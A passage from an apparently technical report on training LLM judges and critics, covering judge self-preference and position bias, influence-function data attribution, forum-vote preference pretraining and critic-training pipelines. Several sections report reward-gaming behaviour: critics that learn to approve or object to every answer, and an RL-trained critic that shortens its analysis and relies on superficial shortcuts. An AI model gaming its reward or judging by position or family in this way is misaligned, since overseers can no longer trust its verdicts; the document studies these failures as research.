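Every judge gave its own model family roughly 3 to 8 points more than the other judges did. Answer order had a larger effect, since swapping the answers reversed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons. Random choices would reverse the winner only half the time, so some judges must have been choosing by position rather than content.

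Judges may prefer answers from their own model family partly because the text is more familiar to them. They assigned about twice the probability per token to answers from their own family. When Awuni and colleagues included this probability in their statistical model, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%. This is a correlation, and predictable answers could share other qualities that a judge rewards.

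This can be reconciled with the story experiment, in which post-training barely increased the preference for predictable writing, if judges acquire that preference in pre-training. OLMo 2's base model already leaned towards predictable stories, although Zephyr's did not. Measuring family preference at every checkpoint of several open models would show whether it starts in pre-training.

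## Tracing an ability to individual training documents

Comparing checkpoints and training on altered data do not show which individual documents gave a model an ability. The direct test would be to remove one document, train the model again and measure how the ability changes, but nobody could repeat this for billions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017.

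### The influence function

A researcher first chooses a query, which is a piece of text that represents the behaviour of interest, such as a correct verdict on a wrong answer. The model's loss on the query is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to that text, so a lower loss means that the model is more likely to write it. If the model trained on *N* examples, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, write the estimated effect of removing example *i* in this form:

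change in query loss ≈ (1/*N*) × *q*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*ᵢ

- *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the training example. It has one number for each weight in the model, the rate at which the loss on that example changes as the weight increases. Training moves the weights the opposite way, so *g*ᵢ records the direction in which the example pulled them.
- *H*, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse turns a pull into a movement. The same pull moves the weights a long way where the loss is nearly flat and only a little where it curves steeply.
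- *q* is the gradient of the query loss, the rate at which that loss responds when each weight moves.

A positive result means that removing the example would raise the query loss, so the example helped. Some papers reverse the sign because they describe the effect of giving an example more weight instead of removing it.

The formula is easy to check on a "model" with a single weight, θ, that has to be as close as possible to the numbers 1, 2 and 6. If the loss on each number *x* is ½(θ − *x*)², the best θ is the mean, 3. The estimated effect of removing the 6 is as follows:

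1. The gradient for the 6 is θ − *x* = 3 − 6 = −3.
2. The curvature is 1, because the gradient rises by 1 whenever θ does. Its inverse is also 1.
3. The quantity of interest is θ itself, so *q* is 1.
4. The estimated change is ⅓ × 1 × 1 × (−3) = −1, which gives a new θ of 2.0.

The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the estimated change is in the right direction but only two thirds of the right size. The estimate measures how θ responds to a tiny reduction in the weight of the 6, and assumes that θ keeps responding at the same rate until the 6 is removed. But θ changes faster as that weight falls, because the other two numbers make up a growing share of the total weight. For a mean, this error shrinks as the data grows. With 1,000 numbers, it would be 0.1% of the true change.

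### Why large models need approximations

The Hessian of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 49 billion billion entries, so it is too large to store or invert. The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier, and a neural network's loss can curve downwards in some directions. For this reason, Dai and colleagues interpret the score as the model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a prediction of how the model would behave if retrained without that sentence.

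Curvature-based methods replace the Hessian with something smaller. One widely used version, EK-FAC, treats the model's layers as independent and builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied EK-FAC to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Even with this shortcut, ranking all the pre-training data for one query would have taken about as much compute as pre-training, because the method needs a gradient for every document, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens.

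Gradient similarity is a simpler method that compares the gradients of the query and the document directly, without the curvature. Text search is simpler still because it doesn't use the model. The usual method, BM25, scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight.

Training-trajectory methods instead calculate how leaving an example out of one training step would have changed the weights, and how each later step would have altered that change. In a model with one weight, a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each later step multiplies the change by 0.9, so 35% of it remains after 10 steps and 0.5% after 50. These methods do not require training to have reached a minimum, but their errors accumulate over the training run.

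Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that the main avoidable error came from assuming the wrong optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Existing methods assumed the simplest rule, but most developers use AdamW, which rescales each weight's changes and carries some of them over to later steps. When Deng and colleagues accounted for AdamW in GPT-2, the rank correlation between estimated effects and those from actual retraining rose from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate they tried. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose from 0.16 to only 0.28 at the highest learning rate, but from 0.33 to 0.67 at one-twelfth of that rate. The errors grew with the learning rate and the number of remaining training steps, so the effect of a document seen early in pre-training should be especially hard to estimate.

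| Kind of method | What it compares | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature-based | Gradients, adjusted for curvature | EK-FAC, K-FAC, TRAK, TrackStar | Expensive, with an approximate Hessian |
| Gradient similarity | Unadjusted gradients | Grad-Dot, GradSim | Ignores curvature |
| Training trajectory | An example's effect through later steps | TracIn, AdamW-influence | Errors accumulate over long runs |
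| Internal-state similarity | The model's hidden states | RepSim | Does not estimate the effect of training |
| Text search | Shared words | BM25 | Ignores the model |

These methods often give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) applied 12 of them to 35 fine-tuned models. Methods that used different kinds of information ranked documents very differently, and the correlation between gradient methods and text-embedding methods was negligible. The paper also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind, where guessing would give 50%. These accuracy figures may overstate the agreement, because the test fitted a separate weight for each query and allowed it to be negative,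 so two methods that ranked the documents in exactly opposite orders would have counted as agreeing.

### Posing a query about critique

Influence functions require a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. Accuracy jumps when a verdict switches from wrong to right, so researchers use probabilities instead. In the razor problem from the first section, a model wrongly answered 75 cents. A researcher could use any of several queries to find which documents help a model catch this error.

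The simplest is the loss on the correct verdict, "incorrect". Another is the loss on a correction, such as "Wait, the second pack was free, so Heather paid $2", placed after the flawed working. Most of the words in that correction are about razors and arithmetic, so the top documents could easily be about shopping or subtraction, or could simply contain "wait". A third option is the margin between the two verdicts:

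*m* = log *p*("incorrect") − log *p*("correct")

The margin is most useful when the query includes both right and wrong answers. For example, document A might make the model more likely to call any answer incorrect, while document B helps it tell wrong answers from right ones.

| | Effect on *m* after a wrong answer | Effect on *m* after a right answer | Balanced score (first minus second) |
|---|---|---|---|
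| Document A | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Document B | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

A query based only on the wrong answer would rank A above B, but the balanced query ranks B above A. In signal detection terms, A moves the criterion and B improves sensitivity.

Dai and colleagues used a margin of this kind to study grammar, comparing the probabilities of a correct sentence and an incorrect one. Their loss for each pair is −log σ(*m*), where *m* is the margin and σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*m*)). This loss gives more weight to difficult pairs. A pair that the model gets right by a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.05, a tie has 0.5, and a pair it gets wrong by 2 has 0.88.

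*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it matters that a query contrasts a correct sentence with an incorrect one. For facts and two of the four points of grammar tested, a query with only the correct sentence ranked documents in much the same way as the contrast did. For the other two points of grammar, the correct sentence alone was not enough to reproduce the ranking. Tracing verdicts seems likely to require the contrast, since a document can make the word "incorrect" more probable without teaching the model anything about errors.

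Even a balanced margin reflects both checking and solving, because a document that explains how to price a free pack would also improve the verdict. One remedy would be to score the same documents for a second query, the loss on a correct solution to the problem. Documents that rank highly for both queries probably improve the model's arithmetic.

The wording of the query also affects which training examples are selected. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, wrote five versions of the same query examples, changing only incidental wording or formatting, and used each version to select the top 5% of a fine-tuning collection. With a gradient method called LESS and a small Qwen model, two selections for grade-school mathematics shared only about 23% of their examples. The average across five benchmarks was about 54%. Using gradients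 from one stable middle layer, together with a measure of similarity in meaning, made the selections more consistent, but they still varied considerably.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, avoided depending on one piece of text by replacing the query loss with the strength of a chosen direction in the model's hidden states, such as one associated with "evil" behaviour. They ranked fine-tuning examples by their influence on that direction, removed the top ones and retrained. On all four datasets, this reduced the behaviour more than removing the examples ranked highest by an ordinary influence function, and it took about the same amount of computation. The critique vector found in reasoning models could serve as such a direction, but it would first need testing on balanced answers, since a direction that merely makes the model say "wait" would lead to the wrong documents.

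### What researchers have traced

In the best-known attribution study of reasoning, now two years old, Ruis and colleagues compared 40 factual questions with 40 mathematical ones, which involved two-step arithmetic, slopes or linear equations. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential training documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared in the top 500, even when they were elsewhere in the sample of training documents.

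A document that influenced a model's answer to one slope problem tended to influence its answers to other slope problems, and many of the top documents showed how to calculate a slope in formulas or code. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned procedures from many documents instead of retrieving answers from a few. Code was overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful documents, so the result does not imply that adding any kind of code would help. When they tested their rankings by retraining on fine-tuning data, removing the top-ranked documents lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. They did not retrain the large models without the top pre-training documents.

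If checking works like these procedures, the relevant documents might include worked examples of testing an answer in any subject. Ruis and colleagues did not test this, because they had the models solve problems rather than judge solutions.

Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, came closer. (This is a different team from the Kou and colleagues who counted "wait".) They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 17,000 reasoning traces, then estimated how much each trace raised the probability of correct answers to mathematics and coding problems. To score a sentence within a trace, they removed it and recalculated:

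influence of sentence = influence of full trace − influence of trace without the sentence

They classified the sentences by behaviour. Exploration meant looking for another method after reaching the right answer, which many researchers consider wasted effort. In a worked example, exploration had more positive influence than verification on both mathematics and coding. Across the dataset, backtracking was especially valuable for mathematics, and setting subgoals was more useful for coding.

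The researchers then had GPT-4o cut the exploration from every trace and retrained the model. Accuracy fell from 77.2% to 73.8% on MATH-500 and from 33.8% to 32.0% on a coding benchmark. This is better evidence than the influence scores, because the researchers changed the training data. However, the cuts also shortened the traces, and the coding difference is about seven problems out of 400. Cutting other sentences of the same length instead, as a control, would show whether the loss of exploration in particular caused the drop in accuracy.

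A second retraining test supports the method less clearly than the paper suggests. The scores were higher for hard mathematics problems and easy coding ones, and a training set rebuilt to favour such problems raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 10% to 20%, or from three problems to six. The paper says that the opposite mixture, with easy mathematics and hard coding, performed worst. But that mixture also beat the original data on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and did worse than it on the other two benchmarks.

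The most influential tokens in mathematical traces included "Wait", "However", "Verify" and openings such as "Okay, so I". If the correct answers used in the query included the model's written reasoning, part of this result is automatic, because training on "wait" makes text that contains "wait" more probable, whether or not the word helps the model find an error.

### Tracing stated confidence

A model that states how likely its answer is to be right is in effect judging its own work. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to trace these statements to training documents. They had models answer a question and then give a probability between 0 and 1 that the answer was correct. For each reply, they used a text search to retrieve ten training documents resembling the question and answer, and ten resembling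 the request for a probability and the number given. They scored all 20 by gradient similarity and compared every document in one group with every document in the other. They then divided the number of comparisons in which the document about the content scored higher by the number in which the document about confidence did.

The ratio was 0.78 for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and 1.42 for the 7-billion one, which means that documents about the content won about 44% of comparisons in the larger model and 59% in the smaller. Xia and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. Both models learned from the same mixture of pre-training text, so a difference in that mixture cannot explain the gap.

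One of the paper's checks weakens this interpretation. When the researchers left the stated probability out of the query, the ratios hardly changed, at 0.75 and 1.41. The gradient covered the whole exchange, including the question and the fixed request for a probability, and the model's number was only a small part of it. If removing the number makes almost no difference, the scores mostly reflect the surrounding text and are poor evidence of where the number came from. The researchers instead treat the small change as a sign that the method is robust.

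The study also shows that a single top document can be misleading. For the larger model, more than half of the highest-scoring documents were pre-training texts about confidence, but the documents about content had a higher average score. The researchers warn against relying on the top example. They did not retrain any model without the documents they found.

No published study appears to have traced a model's ability to critique to individual training documents. Researchers have traced solutions, facts, grammar and stated confidence, but not a model's verdicts on a balanced set of answers or its explanations of what is wrong with them. The best evidence about which data teaches models to check answers comes from the retry-data and OpenWebMath interventions, which tested kinds of text rather than individual documents. Studies of biased judges have found patterns in preference data but have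 not traced a verdict to particular preference pairs.

### Testing the methods on practical tasks

Attribution methods should work on cases where researchers already know the answer before anyone relies on them to explain critique. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on three practical tasks: choosing training data, finding unsafe examples and finding the evidence for a fact. No method was best at all three.

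In data selection, methods that used little computing power often did as well as those that used much more. The researchers continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on documents chosen by each method. At the later of two checkpoints, random documents gave an average benchmark score of 49.83, while gradient similarity and BM25 both gave 50.26, though gradient similarity used about 11 times as much computing power. A classifier trained to recognise educational pages did slightly better than either, at 50.63.

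The safety task is the most relevant to critique. The researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and tested how well each method could find them. In a harder version, the ordinary data also contained safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as refusals of harmful requests. The table shows each method's area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

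| Method | Ordinary data only | With similar-looking safe examples |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-state similarity, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| EK-FAC, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| WildGuard, a dedicated safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The attribution methods relied heavily on style. A search for the sources of critique would face the same difficulty, because text can sound like a correction without finding any errors. For example, a forum reply that begins "Actually, that's wrong" and then attacks a correct answer looks much like a sound correction.

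In their test on facts, Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting examples, such as Microsoft with Google, so that a method could not succeed by matching words. BM25 then placed only 24% to 31% of the relevant examples in its top 50, compared with 49% to 63% for gradient similarity.

### Building data with a known answer

The newest evaluations control the training data more closely. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns the same value. They knew exactly which documents stated each fact, and they varied the number of documents per fact.

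When each fact appeared in only one document, TRAK ranked that document first about 90% of the time, and EK-FAC did so 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK's top 50 included fewer than 10% of the relevant documents, and EK-FAC's included 45%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the queries reduced TRAK's score almost to zero. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a name that no other document contained.

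Yu and colleagues found two reasons for the failures. First, words that the model has learned thoroughly contribute very little to the score, even when they state the fact, because the ordinary loss has a small gradient on them. If the model gives a token probability *p*, that gradient is (1 − *p*) times the gradient of an alternative loss called negative log-odds, −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], so at a *p* of 0.99 it is only 1% as large. Second, hundreds of irrelevant words can outweigh a few relevant ones.

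Simple gradient similarity had a recall of 1% in a test with 50 documents per fact and the misleading documents included. Keeping only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised recall to 30%, changing the loss raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. In a separate test with real facts, removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 8% with the usual loss and by 40% with the changed loss.

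Both problems probably make critique harder to trace. A useful correction may be one sentence in a long forum thread, and a model that habitually writes "wait" may predict the word so confidently that the gradient for that word is almost zero.

In November, Sindlinger and colleagues added a check of whether the supposed source mattered. They trained two small GPT-2 models, one with sentences that had a given property and one with every such sentence they could find removed. They kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong, then examined the ten most influential sentences for each case.

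| What the model had learned | Highest share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| Which quantifiers can follow "there are", as in "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Word order in certain questions | 51% |
| When words such as "anymore" are allowed | 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, from a general collection | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | 26% |

The figure for question order and "anymore" is the paper's upper limit for the two combined. For facts, the researchers counted a sentence as a hit only if it mentioned both names, such as Paris and France. In the Wikipedia model, K-FAC's top ten contained both names 19% of the time and only one 66% of the time.

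A low figure may understate how well the method worked. The filter for facts also removed many sentences that mentioned only one of the names, so some of the supposed misses may have helped the model learn. For grammar, most of the other top sentences were related to the property. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself".

### Indirect evidence and the disagreements between tests

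In an October study, Dai and colleagues show that such indirect evidence can be important. They studied 15 points of grammar in five models trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each point, they set aside the sentences that directly illustrated it, then retrained without the 60,000 most influential of the rest. In all 15 cases and all five models, accuracy fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median difference was about 12 percentage points.

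The effect was also specific. Removing the sentences identified for one point of grammar lowered accuracy on that point by a median of 11.4 percentage points, but on other points by only 0.3. This is strong evidence that influence functions can find groups of documents that matter for a particular ability. In five cases, the researchers also removed 60,000 direct examples, which lowered accuracy less. The comparison somewhat favors the indirect examples, because the researchers chose those for their influence and the direct ones at random.

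Text search with BM25 had mixed results across the tests. It was very good at finding invented functions, weak after Jiao and colleagues changed the names, and perfect on "himself" and "herself" in Sindlinger and colleagues' test. Its performance likely depends on whether the query shares distinctive words with the relevant documents. As the first section noted, a verdict may share none with the text from which the model learned to check, so BM25 would probably be poor at finding the training documents behind critique.

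The results also differ on whether accounting for curvature helps. K-FAC beat plain gradient similarity on all the grammar and facts that Sindlinger and colleagues tested, but in *DATE-LM*, gradient similarity beat EK-FAC at finding evidence for facts. This may be because Sindlinger and colleagues scaled all gradients to the same length, while documents with large gradients dominated the EK-FAC scores in *DATE-LM*. However, in Sindlinger and colleagues' results for facts, scaling also pushed fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23" towards the top, because one relevant name makes up a large part of a very short text.

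### Abilities spread over many documents

The skill of checking probably comes from far more documents than any single fact does, so it is harder to trace. Suppose training raised the log-probability of a correct answer by 2. If 20 documents contributed equally, each would account for 0.1. If 100,000 did, each would account for 0.00002. An error of 0.001 in each document's estimated contribution would hardly affect a ranking of the documents in the first case, but would make the ranking almost entirely noise in the second.

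Adding up the scores does not solve the problem. In the example with 1, 2 and 6, the estimated effect of removing the 2 is +⅓ and that of removing the 6 is −1, which together would lower θ from 3 to about 2.33. But removing both leaves only the 1, so θ actually falls to 1. The sum is wrong because each estimate assumes that the other numbers are still there. Similarly, if thousands of documents teach the same kind of check, removing any one changes almost nothing because the others still teach it, but removing all of them could eliminate the skill.

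Researchers can therefore learn more from groups of documents than from individual ones. Ruis and colleagues found that total influence varied less across reasoning questions than across factual ones. This suggests that a sample of the data misses less of what matters for reasoning than for facts, since a fact may depend on a document the sample leaves out. With checking, a sample might reliably show that code reviews matter more than encyclopedia articles, even if the ranking of individual code reviews means little.

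A training document can rank first by chance, because some document will be at the top even if the scores are noise. A high score can also come from shared style or wording, from help with the underlying problem, or from approximations in the method. To show that the top documents caused an ability, researchers have to remove them, retrain the model, and compare it with one retrained after removing similar documents chosen at random.

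Researchers could use the open OLMo models to trace the ability to critique to individual training documents. They could rank pre-training documents with a balanced query about verdicts, group the highest-scoring ones by kind, such as forum corrections, proofs and discussions of bugs, and then resume training from a saved checkpoint with one kind replaced at a time. If replacing forum corrections reduced the model's sensitivity (d′) to wrong answers more than replacing matched forum posts did, without changing its ability to solve the same problems, those corrections would be a cause of its ability to judge.

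## Designing a training pipeline for judges and critics

Developers can train a better critic without knowing which documents taught its base model to check answers. Influence scores could in principle help them choose training data, but the selections change too much with the wording of the query. Instead, developers usually have a model imitate a few thousand written critiques, then use RL to reward correct verdicts. Some add an earlier stage that uses votes from internet forums.

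### Forum votes as an earlier stage

Preference labels from paid annotators are expensive, but forum users label answers for free when they vote. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early Anthropic paper, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) added a stage called preference model pre-training between ordinary pre-training and fine-tuning on human preferences. They used data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and vandalised Wikipedia pages that editors had restored. With this stage, large models learned more from 500 or 5,000 labelled pairs on tasks such as choosing the better summary.

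They also found that learning from comparisons worked better than imitating good examples when answers could be ranked from worse to better, as summaries can. The two methods performed about the same on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a program passes its tests.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tried the idea on a much larger scale. (This is a different team from the one behind *Critique Fine-Tuning*.) They paired replies to the same post and treated the one with more net votes as better. The model learns to give each reply a score, *r*, so that

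probability that A is better than B = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B)

where σ is the function from the previous section. If A scores one point more than B, the probability is 73%.

The team first trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The table shows their accuracy on four tests of judging.

| Source of the votes | Human preferences | Questions with checkable answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
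|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% | 60.7% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics site only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |

This experiment varied the data and measured judging directly, unlike the mixture experiments described earlier. The team trained the same base model separately on equal numbers of pairs from each of the three forums, so the choice of forum caused the differences. Pairs from the mathematics site worked about as well as pairs from Stack Exchange as a whole, so the data did not need to cover a wide range of subjects. Stack Exchange users may vote more for correctness than Reddit users do, but the team did not test this.

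Wang and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. The benefit of more data depended on the kind of judgement.

| Kind of judgement | Examples | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spotting a planted factual error, or a well-written answer that is off topic | Loss fell steadily for models of every size |
| Objective | Choosing the correct answer in mathematics, coding or science | Loss fell on more tests for larger models, with little or no improvement for smaller ones |
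| Subjective | Predicting which answer a person or an AI judge prefers | No clear trend |

Loss can fall without the model making more right choices. The team attributes the flat subjective results to style influencing the model less as training went on, while some raters preferred longer or richer answers. If so, the results were flat because the model was moving away from those raters' taste, not because it had stopped improving.

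The forum stage also helped when the team later fine-tuned on human preferences. Many subtasks improved by more than 5%, and the gains were largest where human data was scarce, so a developer with a large model and few labels has good reason to try it. But training on votes teaches a model only to score answers, and the study did not test whether the model also learned to explain what was wrong with them.

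### Seed critiques, then rewards for verdicts

Yang and colleagues built their critic, DeepCritic, from a small set of unusually thorough critiques. They made them as follows:

1. They took mathematics solutions from PRM800K, in which people had marked each step as right or wrong.
2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critiqued each step separately, up to the first error.
3. The same model then checked the step by another method or looked for flaws in its first critique. It made 16 attempts, and the researchers picked one whose verdict matched the human label.
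4. They discarded the whole solution if any step had no matching verdict.
5. The model merged the two critiques of each step into one continuous passage.

This produced about 4,500 critiques of whole solutions. In 14% of the critiques of wrong steps, the model first accepted the step and then changed its verdict. The data therefore resembles retry data, except that the mistakes are in judging rather than solving.

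Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these critiques and then trained it with RL, giving a reward of 1 when it identified the first wrong step or correctly reported that there was none. For the labels, they tried using 40,700 solutions labelled by humans and 14,200 labelled automatically. To label a solution automatically, they cut it off after every step and had a 7-billion-parameter model finish it several times. They marked a step as the first error if every continuation from that point on failed, while most continuations from earlier steps succeeded. This method can mislabel a correct step as an error if the rest of the solution is too difficult for the model to finish.

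The table shows the average F1 score on six sets of solutions.

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.1 |
| After fine-tuning on 4,500 critiques | 54.1 |
| Then RL on 14,200 automatic labels | 63.5 |
| Then RL on 40,700 human labels, instead of the automatic ones | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which wrote the critiques | 54.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4 |

Fine-tuning made the small model perform as well as its teacher, and RL improved it further. But the DeepSeek model in the last row, which was trained on reasoning traces but not specifically as a critic, did as well as the version with automatic labels. The two started from different models, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests testing an existing reasoning model before paying for critiques.

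The stage-by-stage scores show that each stage helped, but not why. Yang and colleagues did not try RL without the seed critiques, or fine-tuning on only the first critique of each step. The 20-point gain could have come from the double-checking, the filter, or learning to write at length before giving a verdict. The human labels also differed from the automatic ones in number as well as quality.

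The reward covered only the verdict, so the explanation could still be wrong. In the paper's case study, the critic checks a solution to the problem of finding the remainder when 2⁸ is divided by 5. It marked step 4 as the first error, and that step does contain a mistake about 2⁷. But the error it described was a claim about 2⁸ that appears only in step 5. It had also accepted a false rule about powers in step 3.

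The trained critic was still useful for revision. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct critiqued its own answers to MATH-500 problems, revision changed 0.8% of answers from wrong to right and 2.6% from right to wrong. With DeepCritic's feedback, those figures were 4.6% and 1.4%.

### Why rewarding the revised answer is not enough

Another approach is to reward a critic when its feedback leads to a correct answer. *Critique-RL* tested this with a separate model that wrote and revised the answers and was frozen while the critic trained. The critics' verdicts remained poor under three versions of the reward.

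For example, suppose 65 of 100 answers are right, and two critics judge them without checking any. One critic approves every answer. The other objects to every answer, which leads the answering model to correct 10 wrong answers and spoil 13 right ones.

| Reward | Total for approving everything | Total for objecting to everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the revised answer is right | 65 | 62 |
| Change in correctness after revision | 0 | −3 |
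| 1 for a repaired answer, 0.2 for a right answer left right | 13 | 20.4 |

The first two rewards favour a critic that always approves, and the third favours one that always objects. In the experiments, too, the first two rewards produced critics that preserved right answers but corrected few wrong ones, while the third produced critics that corrected more wrong answers but also made more right ones wrong. Each critic became better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

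*Critique-RL* fine-tunes the critic on critiques, then trains it in two further stages. The first stage rewards the critic only for correct verdicts. The second rewards it when the revised answer is right, adds 0.2 for a correct verdict, and penalizes it for drifting from the first-stage model. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH problems.

| Training of the critic | Right answers after revision | Correct verdicts |
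|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | |
| Fine-tuning only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Earlier RL method that rewards revised answers | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both stages, with no verdict reward or drift penalty in the second | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

Since 63.1% of the original answers were wrong, a critic that called every answer wrong would have scored 63.1% on verdicts. Fine-tuning alone did barely better. The second stage alone, which includes a direct reward for correct verdicts, reached 79.7%, so most of the improvement came from that reward. Adding the first stage gained another 3.1 points but doubled the length of training. The verdict reward is therefore the essential part of the pipeline, and the evidence for using two stages is weaker.

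### When reinforcement learning makes a critic worse

Rewarding verdicts does not always work either. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained critics for AI agents that improve machine-learning programs. Testing each proposed change means training a model, so they wanted a critic that could predict from a description whether the change would help.

The researchers ran about 28,000 proposed changes and recorded the results. A model wrote a neutral summary of each change, without persuasive claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote critiques for about 11,000 examples. If any of eight attempts predicted the result correctly, the researchers kept one of those. If none did, they ruled out the most common wrong prediction and tried again. If that also failed, they told Gemini the result and had it write a critique to match. About 24% of the critiques came from this last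 step, and these may contain reasons that Gemini invented to fit the known result.

The researchers tested two formats. In the freestyle format, the critic reasoned freely. In the criterion-guided format, it had to compare the old and new versions on each of a fixed list of criteria that Claude Opus 4.8 had written for the task, but it could decide how much weight to give each. After fine-tuning, RL rewarded correct predictions on another 15,700 examples, split equally among improvements, ties and losses.

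| Qwen-3.5-9B critic | Freestyle | Criterion-guided |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 61.0% | 62.4% |
| After RL | 49.1% | 66.7% |

The untrained model scored 49.9%. Fine-tuning helped about equally in both formats, but RL then removed the whole gain in the freestyle format. Bai and colleagues report that the freestyle critic's analyses became shorter and relied on superficial shortcuts. This may be because the verdict reward did nothing to preserve the analysis, while the list of criteria forced the critic to keep comparing. The paper gives one result for each format, so a repeat would help show whether the pattern is general.

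The scores are also less impressive than they look. The test set came from data in which 58.4% of the changes were improvements. If the test set had the same proportion, always predicting an improvement would have scored about 58%, which is 4 points below fine-tuning and 8 points below RL.

The critics were still useful. When agents used them to choose which of 16 ideas to test, the average score on 20 tasks held out from the critics' training rose from 30.4 to 34.2. Using Qwen-3.5-9B without critic training raised the score to 32.5, so more than half of the gain did not require that training.

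### What human critiques add to preference labels

A judge that guesses between two answers will be right half the time, so rewarding correct verdicts also strengthens many bad explanations that happen to end in the right choice. *EnGRICH* addresses this with 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000 have a human critique and 48,000 have only a label.

A helper model learns from the human critiques to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. During RL, the judge gets no reward for a wrong verdict and a reward of 1 for a right one, plus a bonus that depends on how many of the points it covers correctly. If all of the judge's attempts at a pair are wrong, the helper shows it which points it missed, without revealing the answer, and the judge tries again. The helper also keeps learning, so that it can write checklists for the 48,000 pairs without human critiques.

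The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B. The averages for the last three rows but one come from the seven benchmark scores in the paper's ablation.

| Training | Average on seven benchmarks | Right verdicts with an unreliable critique |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | |
| Imitating the human critiques | 65.2% | |
| RL on preference labels | 67.4% | |
| Checklists used only for the 12,000 pairs with human critiques | 67.4% | 22.1% |
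| Full method without the bonus | 68.2% | 25.8% |
| Full method without further training of the helper | 66.7% | 23.0% |
| Full method | 70.3% | 17.1% |

Imitating the human critiques raised Gemma's average by about 2 points, less than RL on labels did. It lowered the average of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, from 62.9% to 61.4%. Using the checklists only where human critiques existed gave the same average as using labels alone. The critiques were more useful when the helper extended their standards to the other 48,000 pairs.

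Another experiment kept all 60,000 labels and changed only how many pairs had human critiques, from none to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000. Benchmark scores and the quality of the judge's critiques rose as the number of human critiques increased. This is good evidence that critiques add something to labels. However, Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model, had turned the human critiques into the checklists used to train the helper, so some of the benefit may have come from that model's knowledge rather than from the people who wrote the critiques.

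### A worked design for a code-review critic

Suppose a company needs a critic that reads a proposed code change, decides whether it is correct, and identifies any faulty lines. The table lists the steps of a possible pipeline and the support for each.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Test the untrained model with several prompts | Direct evidence that prompts change verdicts, though not from code review |
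| Decide whether to elicit an ability or add data | Inference |
| Fine-tune on filtered critiques, then reward verdicts | Direct evidence, including from code |
| Reward successful repairs afterwards | Direct evidence in mathematics, inference for code |
| Add bug fixes to mid-training | Inference |
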